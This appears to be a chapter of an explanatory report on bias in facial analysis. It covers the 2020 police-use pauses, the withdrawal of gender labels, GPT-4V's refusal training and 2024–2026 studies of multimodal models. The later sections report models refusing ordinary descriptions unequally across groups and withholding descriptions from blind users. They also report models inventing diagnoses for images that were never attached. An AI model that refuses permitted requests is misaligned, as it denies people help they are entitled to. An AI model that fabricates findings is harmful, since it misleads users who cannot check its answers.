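IBM acted first and went furthest. On 8 June its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to members of Congress that IBM "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software". The letter, reprinted with commentary in *IBM takes a stand on race and bias*, applied to all customers and covered facial analysis, the kind of software Gender Shades had tested, as well as face recognition. IBM would stop marketing, selling and updating the products but keep supporting existing clients as needed, according to Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020).

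Amazon followed on 10 June with a one-year moratorium on police use of its face recognition. Its announcement, *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, exempted organisations that use the service to rescue trafficking victims and reunite missing children with their families.

On 11 June, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell face recognition to US police departments "until we have a national law in place, grounded in human rights" (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*). He added that Microsoft was not supplying any US police department at the time (Los Angeles Times, 2020, *Microsoft says it won't sell facial recognition software to police*). VentureBeat reported that IBM had no publicly known face recognition contracts in the United States. Amazon was the only one of the three companies with a publicly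 known US police customer.

None of the three attributed its decision to Gender Shades. Krishna named George Floyd, Ahmaud Arbery and Breonna Taylor, and wrote that IBM opposed the use of such technology for mass surveillance and racial profiling. He urged companies and police to test AI for bias and report the results, but did not mention the errors of IBM's own products. Amazon mentioned neither bias nor the protests in its short statement. Its only stated reason was that a year might allow Congress to pass suitable rules. Smith said the moment called on Microsoft "to listen more, to learn more and most importantly to do more".

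The timing suggests that the protests were the immediate trigger for Amazon. Its shareholders had voted down a halt to government sales in May 2019, four months after Raji and Buolamwini published the first audit to include Rekognition. The head of AWS had also said he would sell to any government as long as it was legal. Amazon reversed its position 16 days after Floyd's death. Pisani (2020) noted in *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year* that the company did not say why it was acting then. At Microsoft, two days before Smith spoke, more than 250 employees had urged the chief executive to end police contracts.

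IBM's move away from face recognition began before the protests. The company told Axios that it had made the decision over a period of months, and Raji and colleagues record that it had already removed face recognition from its public service in September 2019. The protests may have determined when and how IBM announced its exit.

The audits still mattered because they gave opponents evidence to use when the protests came. Reuters' *Amazon Suspends Police Use of Its Facial Recognition Software for One Year* cited Rekognition's trouble identifying the gender of darker-skinned people as a reason critics doubted the technology. That research had tested how the software labeled gender, whereas Amazon stopped selling face matching to police.

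### What became of the pauses

Amazon extended its moratorium in 2021 without an end date, and it was still in force in the service terms that AWS updated in May 2026. The moratorium bars police departments from using Rekognition's face comparison feature in criminal investigations, except to find missing persons, and does not mention labels for gender or other facial attributes. The same terms set conditions for "law enforcement agencies" that do use face comparison in criminal investigations, including giving public notice and having a trained person make any decision that affects someone's civil liberties.

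The scope of the moratorium has since caused disputes. After the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was using Rekognition, Amazon told Computer Weekly that nothing in the disclosure indicated a violation. In a UK lawsuit, former employee Charles Forrest alleged that Amazon had broken its promise by selling Rekognition services to British police. Amazon maintained that it had kept the moratorium worldwide, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*.

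Microsoft set no end date for its pledge because it had tied the pledge to a national law. It later wrote the ban into the terms of its Azure face service, and in May 2024 added a similar ban to its terms for using OpenAI's models through Azure.

### Google and Microsoft drop gender labels

Under the police pauses, companies could still sell gender classification to everyone else, but Google and Microsoft were also withdrawing the gender labels. In February 2020 Google told developers that its image-labelling service would label people "person" instead of "man" or "woman". It said that no one can infer a person's gender from appearance, and cited its AI principle of avoiding unfair bias. Google had never offered a gender classifier for faces, but its general image labels also assigned gender. Scheuerman and colleagues describe a picture of a trans man with long wavy hair and red lipstick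 that Google's service labelled "lady".

Microsoft went further on 21 June 2022, when it announced that it would retire the parts of its face service that inferred emotional state, gender, age, smiling, facial hair, hair and make-up. The features closed to new customers that day, and existing customers had until June 2023. The company said that people could use such inferences to stereotype others, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services. It added that scientists do not agree on what emotions are, and that inferences of emotion from faces may not carry over between regions and demographic groups. Microsoft kept selling face recognition, but customers now had to apply for access.

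Microsoft had therefore already nearly eliminated the measured error gap in the gender classifier it was withdrawing. Its reasons for withdrawing it were similar to those of Scheuerman, Raji and their colleagues.

Raji and colleagues observe that when IBM removed features from its public service and Kairos put its own behind an expensive paywall, the products became harder for outsiders to audit, even though business customers might still be using them.

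### GPT-4V: similar accuracy, and refusal anyway

A company can remove a gender label from a service with a fixed list of outputs, but users can ask a multimodal model any question about a photograph. The developer has to decide which questions the model should answer and train it to decline the rest. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) is an early public account of how a company did this. It describes the risks and safety tests of GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images.

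OpenAI cites Gender Shades as one of five studies of bias in narrower vision systems. Its example of such bias, "facial recognition systems having disparate performance based on race", repeats a common confusion about what the 2018 audit tested. OpenAI tested GPT-4V on public collections of face photographs, asking it to pick a person's race, gender or age from five options. It reports similar accuracy across groups.

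That finding is hard to weigh because OpenAI presents it in a chart whose error bars run from the worst to the best result for any race, gender or age, and states no error rates in the text. OpenAI also gives no results by skin tone or for combinations such as darker-skinned women, so a gap like the one Buolamwini and Gebru found could have gone unreported.

OpenAI wrote that even with equal performance, the way people used the tool could still lead to differences in harm, citing Simone Browne's book on the surveillance of Blackness and Ruha Benjamin's on race and technology. It therefore trained the model to refuse most requests to state a person's race, age or similar trait from an image, known as sensitive trait attribution.

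The model also refuses to identify people or to say whether two pictures show the same person. OpenAI reports that it refuses more than 98% of these requests. The remaining category is ungrounded inference, a conclusion that neither the image nor the accompanying text justifies. OpenAI's examples include asking which of several people is more dangerous, or what job a woman in a picture has. Early versions of GPT-4V answered such questions. When outside testers made the model choose between options and explain its choice, its answers often contained stereotypes. When asked to advise a woman in one picture, it focused on body weight and body positivity.

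To teach the model to refuse ungrounded inferences, OpenAI collected problem requests from these testers, had people review them, and added them to the data for post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds. Each example paired an image and a question with the answer OpenAI wanted. When the question asked for the personality type of a person in a photograph, the desired answer was a one-sentence apology and refusal. After this training, GPT-4V refused 100% of requests for ungrounded inferences in OpenAI's internal test. Only half of the refusals were as short as OpenAI wanted, up from 7.5%.

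The 100% figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI does not state how many requests the test contained or how closely they resembled the training examples. A model that refused every question about a person would also score 100%, and OpenAI does not report how often the model mistakenly refused harmless questions. The company called its approach conservative and described the refusals concerning people as "fairly broad but imperfect".

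OpenAI also does not break down refusals by skin tone or any other trait of the person pictured. If the model refuses every request in a test, its refusal rate is the same for every group. Refusal rates could still differ between groups on less clear-cut requests, such as a plain request to describe someone, which the model sometimes answers and sometimes declines. Researchers measured such disparities in later models.

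### The cost to blind users

Some of the strongest objections to refusing requests came from blind and low-vision people. Be My Eyes, an organisation that builds tools for them, began working with OpenAI in March 2023 on an assistant that describes photographs from a user's phone. The number of testers grew from nearly 200 at the start to 16,000 by September, when together they requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day.

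These testers repeatedly asked what people looked like, including people they met, people in social media posts and themselves. OpenAI acknowledged that sighted people get this information by standing in a public place or looking in a mirror. A rule against describing faces withholds it from users like these testers. One tester thanked the developers for descriptions of family members, some of whom had died.

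But blind users are also more vulnerable to the model's mistakes, because they often cannot check its answers against the picture. One tester reported that the model "very confidently" described an item that was not on the menu. If descriptions of darker-skinned people were less accurate, a blind user would have little chance of noticing. Be My Eyes let users switch to a human volunteer, who could check a description or take over when the model failed to recognise something.

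OpenAI decided to make an exception for Be My Eyes and was designing safeguards that would let the product describe faces without naming anyone. It hoped eventually to find a way for blind people to identify others as sighted people do, while addressing privacy risks and bias. Microsoft had made a similar exception in 2022 for Seeing AI, its app for blind people, which kept access to the facial attributes Microsoft was retiring.

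## Trait judgements and unequal refusals in multimodal models, 2024–2026

Since GPT-4V's release, researchers have measured whether multimodal models refuse requests about some groups more often than others. They have also tested whether the models still make more mistakes with darker-skinned people, and whether they judge people's character differently depending on their skin tone. Most of the tested models were small, or a year or more old when the results came out, so the findings are only a rough guide to the newest systems.

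### Gender labels and skin-type labels

Elobaid (2026), in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, tested four models released in 2025 that accept text, images, sound and video. One was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other three, Google's Gemma 3n, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Omni and Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal, were smaller and had downloadable weights.

On the first of two image collections, the models labelled gender correctly 95.4% to 98.8% of the time. Gemini had the largest gap between women and men, at five percentage points (94.2% for women and 99.2% for men). On the second collection, three models scored above 94%, but Phi-4 scored 48.8%, slightly below chance.

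These gaps are far smaller than those of 2017. But unlike Gender Shades, Elobaid did not break the gender results down by skin type, so the average for all women could still hide a high error rate for darker-skinned women.

Elobaid did compare skin types on another task, recognising what a person in a video was doing. No model's accuracy differed by more than five points between groups, and Gemini did best on the darkest-skinned people. But with 20 samples per group, the test could easily miss a modest gap.

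The models did much worse when Elobaid asked them to name a person's Fitzpatrick type. Elobaid counted an answer as correct if it was within one type of the label.

| Model | Type V, first collection | Type VI, first collection | Type V, second collection | Type VI, second collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8% | 84.2% | 97.5% | 93.3% |
| Gemma 3n | 36.7% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 0.0% |
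| Qwen 2.5 Omni | 5.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 0.0% | 0.0% | 96.2% | 15.0% |

In summarising the first collection, Elobaid says the three smaller models had 0% to 5% accuracy on types V and VI, which overlooks Gemma's 36.7% on type V.

The zeros come largely from models that gave nearly everyone the same answer. Qwen labelled 96.2% of the first collection and 99.8% of the second as type III. Under the one-type tolerance, a model that always answers III is right about types II to IV and wrong about I, V and VI, so it averages 50%. Qwen averaged 51.2% and 50.0%, and also got none of the lightest-skinned people right. Phi-4's usual answer was III in the first collection and IV in the second, which explains its jump from 0% to 96.2% on type V. These models are useless for sorting photographs by skin type in an audit, but the result does not show that they describe darker-skinned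 people less accurately in other ways.

None of the four models refused any of the image tasks. They guessed people's country of origin and judged whether two photographs showed the same person, which OpenAI had trained GPT-4V not to do. When matching photographs, Gemini was right for 80.1% of comparisons involving Asian women and 94.5% of those involving Black women or White men.

### Trait judgements and the Monk scale

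A photograph cannot show whether someone is honest, so a model's judgement of honesty cannot be scored as right or wrong. Researchers can still check whether its judgements differ between groups. *Ask Me Again Differently* (Malik, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025) does this with the GRAS (gender, race, age and skin tone) benchmark.

For skin tone, they used the Monk Skin Tone scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). The sociologist Ellis Monk developed it, and Google has adapted it to encourage research on skin-tone bias, according to *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*. Its ten steps allow finer distinctions among darker skin tones than the Fitzpatrick scale does.

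GRAS has 5,010 face images, but the skin-tone results come from 1,440 of them, about 144 per tone. Malik and colleagues took the 50 most positive personality traits, such as "honest" and "trustworthy", and the 50 most negative, such as "corrupt" and "cruel", from a published list that rates how positive each word is. They left out traits that a picture might show, such as "happy". They put each of the 100 traits into five differently worded questions, including "Does the person look [trait]?", which made about 2.5 million queries per model.

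They recorded the probability each model gave to "Yes" as its next word, rather than counting the models' answers. This picks up differences too small to change an answer. For example, a model might give "Yes" a probability of 2% for one group and 4% for another and answer "No" to both.

The five models were released between 2023 and 2025, and all were small and had downloadable weights. For each skin tone, the table gives the share of the 50 negative traits for which the average probability of "Yes" was above the overall average in at least one wording.

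| Model | Tone 1 | Tone 5 | Tone 8 | Tone 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 | 22% | 2% | 82% | 92% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 58% | 0% | 94% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 6% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 44% | 0% | 100% | 98% |
| BLIP-2 | 0% | 8% | 80% | 10% |

Four of the five models associated nearly every negative trait with the darkest tone more than with the average face. Tones 4 and 5 had the most favourable results, while the lightest tone was above average on only 2% to 16% of the positive traits, so results did not worsen steadily from light to dark.

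Malik and colleagues also give each model a bias score from 0 to 100:

Score = (1/4) × Σₐ (number of traits with min(*p*₁, …, *p*₅) ≤ 0.05)

The sum runs over the four attributes *a*: gender, race, age and skin tone. Each *p* comes from a statistical test of whether the probability of "Yes" differs between groups for one wording of the question. A trait counts if the difference is significant for any of the five wordings.

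The models scored 98 to 100. Even an unbiased model would score above 0, which Malik and colleagues treat as the ideal. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so five independent tests have a 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23% chance of at least one. An unbiased model would therefore score between about 5 and 23, depending on how strongly the results for the five wordings are correlated. The models scored far above that range, so the differences are real. But the score counts differences without measuring their size, so a model with tiny but consistent differences could score 100.

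GRAS cannot establish that skin tone causes the differences, because Malik and colleagues did not control for facial expression. Some combinations of age and gender were also scarce among the three lightest tones, which could affect the comparison because the models associated men with more negative traits than women.

The benchmark's results for race give another reason for caution. For faces labelled Black, PaliGemma 2 was above average on 86% of positive traits and 26% of negative ones, but for tone 10 the figures were 24% and 92%. The race results use a different collection of photographs, so differences in lighting, expression or other features of the pictures may explain part of the skin-tone pattern.

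Changing one feature of a picture at a time would give stronger evidence. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) describes a test that edits only the facial cues to race and gender and leaves clothes, pose and background unchanged. The model has to choose between two versions of the same photograph in questions about income, education and safety. This test controls for much of what GRAS could not, but it changes several facial features together and gives the model no option to refuse.

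*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) reports an experiment that changed only skin lightness and tested programs that score how attractive or well made an image is, not models that answer questions. The scores appeared to depend strongly on skin lightness for AI-generated faces, but for real photographs the effect was much smaller and ran in the opposite direction. A test that uses only artificial faces can therefore find a bias that does not appear with real photographs.

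### Refusals that differ with the face

*VISTA* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) compared how often six models refused questions about people from five groups. Five were models with downloadable weights and at most 8 billion parameters, and the sixth was the July 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. All six were at least about two years old when the study appeared in July 2026.

Liao and colleagues generated ten images of people in different settings for each group. They asked each model the same ten questions about every image and sampled ten answers to each question, for 1,000 answers per group and model. Some questions asked for a description and others invited a guess about personality, but none mentioned race. They counted an answer as a refusal if it was blank, declined outright, or warned against judging people by appearance without answering the question.

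| Model | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Middle Eastern | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 64.7% | 54.4% | 60.5% | 49.1% | 58.3% |
| Qwen2-VL | 50.8% | 35.4% | 41.4% | 37.5% | 36.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 1.8% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.6% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 1.2% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| InternVL2 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

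Refusal rates differed by more than 15 points between groups in two models, and the other four hardly refused at all. The groups are racial labels, not measured skin tones, and refusals do not obviously follow skin darkness. Qwen2-VL, for example, refused about equally often for Black and White faces.

Each group's 1,000 answers concern only ten pictures, so the evidence is weaker than it would be with 1,000 different pictures. If a model's refusal rate had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across pictures, the average for ten pictures would have a standard error of about 6 points, and the difference between two groups would have a standard error of about 9. A 15-point gap could then plausibly be due to chance, especially between the highest and lowest of five groups. Liao and colleagues do not report how much refusal rates varied between pictures.

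They repeated the test with ten real photographs per group and report that both models' disparities persisted, but they do not give the new rates. Both models also refused most often for Asian faces, then for Hispanic ones. That makes chance a less likely explanation, but a test with hundreds of faces per group would be much more convincing.

A model that rarely refuses does not necessarily treat people better. LLaVA-NeXT answered almost everything, and one of its answers about a Black person linked facial symmetry and skin tone to personal qualities.

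### Refusals that differ with the words

A model may also refuse because of what the user writes. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) asked two image editors, OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, to make 1,002 AI-generated faces look Hispanic, Black, White or Asian and also gay or straight. They ran the tests in December 2025 and January 2026.

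OpenAI's model refused 23.7% of the 8,016 requests even after five attempts, while Google's refused only five requests in all. OpenAI's model refused requests containing "gay" more often than those containing "straight", and refused more often for "Asian" and "Hispanic" than for "Black" and "White". It also sometimes refused a request and then carried it out on another attempt, so a single attempt is not a reliable measure of its behaviour.

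Both models were much stricter about inferring sexual orientation than about depicting it. They consistently declined to say whether a person was gay or straight when shown one of 150 faces. When asked which of two people was more likely to be gay, they declined more than 90% of the time. Yet the edited faces consistently showed signs of the requested orientation. Software trained to tell the "gay" edits from the "straight" ones was right 83% to 88% of the time, against about 50% when it compared two batches of the same kind. When Datta and colleagues then asked for character sketches of the edited faces without mentioning the edits, sketches of the "gay" versions more often included jobs in fashion and theatre. The models therefore reproduced stereotypes that they would not state when asked directly.

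Small changes in a request's wording can greatly change how often a model refuses it. In a trial run, OpenAI's model refused 79.3% of requests to make someone look Black and with a criminal record, but 17.3% of those that specified no criminal record. After the researchers added an instruction not to include text or make the picture look like a mugshot, both models carried out more than 97% of the requests.

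Other studies varied what users wrote about themselves. In *Refusal as Silence*, Luo, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4V (2023) to classify people in pictures as male or female. With the same pictures, the model refused significantly more often when the user said they were transgender or non-binary. *A Sociotechnical Lens for Evaluating Computer Vision Models* (2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers, gives refusal rates for 630 images. The model refused 32% to 56% of the time for transgender users, depending on the race they stated, and 18% to 40% for non-binary users.

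In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) wrote prompts that referred to an attached chest X-ray, brain scan or picture of a skin mole, but attached no image. Vohra varied the patient's stated age, sex and race and sent 11,700 such requests to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all released in 2026.

The models were asked for a diagnosis from a medical image that was missing, so the right response was to point this out and give no diagnosis. When the prompt about a mole gave no patient description, Claude always declined to diagnose. When the patient was a 65-year-old white man, it diagnosed melanoma 94% of the time. Replacing "skin mole" with "skin lesion" made it decline every time again. GPT-5.4 invented a chest X-ray diagnosis for 64% of Black patients, 55% of white patients and 34% of those who called themselves brown. Gemini rarely invented one for anybody.

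These differences cannot come from faces, because the inputs contained none. A low refusal rate can also be bad for a group. The models gave the most invented diagnoses to the patients they refused least often.

### Why refusals must be counted

An error rate that covers only answered requests can conceal a large difference in service, much as IBM's confidence threshold hid the women who received no label. Consider an invented example in which a model receives a legitimate request about 1,000 images from each of two groups:

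| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Refused | 100 (10%) | 500 (50%) |
| Answered | 900 | 500 |
| Wrong answers (5% of those answered) | 45 | 25 |
| Correct answers | 855 | 475 |

The error rates are equal, but 855 people in group A get a correct answer and only 475 in group B do. If *r* is the refusal rate and *e* is the error rate among answered requests, the share of people who get a correct answer is (1 − *r*)(1 − *e*). Auditors therefore need to report *r* and *e* separately for each group. Reporting only the share of correct answers would not be enough, because a wrong answer may do more harm than a refusal.

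*The Pervasive Blind Spot* (2025) reports a similar result from a test of what models can infer about people from everyday videos. When GPT-4o-mini named a person's occupation, it was right 76.86% of the time, but it answered "unknown" in 96.5% of cases, so it named the right occupation in only about 2.7% of them. The researchers had told models to answer "unknown" when they lacked evidence, so this caution followed instructions, but the accuracy figure is still misleading without the number of answers it is based on.

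### Protection or lost service

A high refusal rate can help or harm a group, depending on the request. If someone asks which of two strangers looks more trustworthy, an answer would be an ungrounded inference, and refusing protects the people in the picture. *CSR-Bench* (2026) describes a test that counts refusal as the correct response when a model is asked to judge competence, intelligence or suitability for a job from appearance alone. But if a blind user asks what a friend is wearing, a refusal just withholds information that a sighted person would have.

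Unequal refusals can be unfair both for ordinary descriptions, where a group with a higher refusal rate gets less help, and for harmful requests, where a group with a lower rate gets less protection. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a text-only test in which models received harmful requests about named groups. The models refused most often when the targets were Jews or Muslims, and American, Canadian and French targets were consistently among those with the lowest refusal rates.

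Six of VISTA's ten questions ask for a description and four invite a guess about the person. Liao and colleagues say that the disparities appear for both kinds but do not give separate refusal rates. Their totals do imply a minimum rate for descriptions. Even if Qwen2-VL refused every request to guess about Asian faces, those refusals would account for only 40 points of its 50.8% refusal rate. The other 10.8 points must be refused descriptions, which means it refused at least 18% of requests for descriptions. By the same arithmetic, Phi-3.5-Vision refused at least 41% of requests to describe Asian faces and at least 15% of requests to describe Middle Eastern faces.

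Developers' general rules do not settle where to draw this line. Anthropic's usage policy, as it stood before a November 2026 update, prohibited using its products to promote discrimination based on race, gender and other protected attributes. When explaining an earlier revision, Anthropic said it continued to restrict profiling and biometric monitoring in law enforcement. Neither rule specifies whether a model should describe a stranger's skin tone to a blind user.

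A refusal may also come from software around the model. OpenAI's safety documentation for ChatGPT Images 2.5 describes a separate monitoring model that checks the image generator's text and picture inputs and its output, and can block either. Someone testing the product from outside may not be able to tell which part caused the refusal, and retraining the image generator would not fix a disparity that came from the monitor.

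Searches of the research literature in December 2026 found no study that changed skin tone alone and counted refusals, and no comparable results for models released in late 2026. Researchers could fill the first gap by lightening and darkening real photographs, as Muthukumar and colleagues did with IBM's gender classifier, and recording how often a model declines to describe each version.
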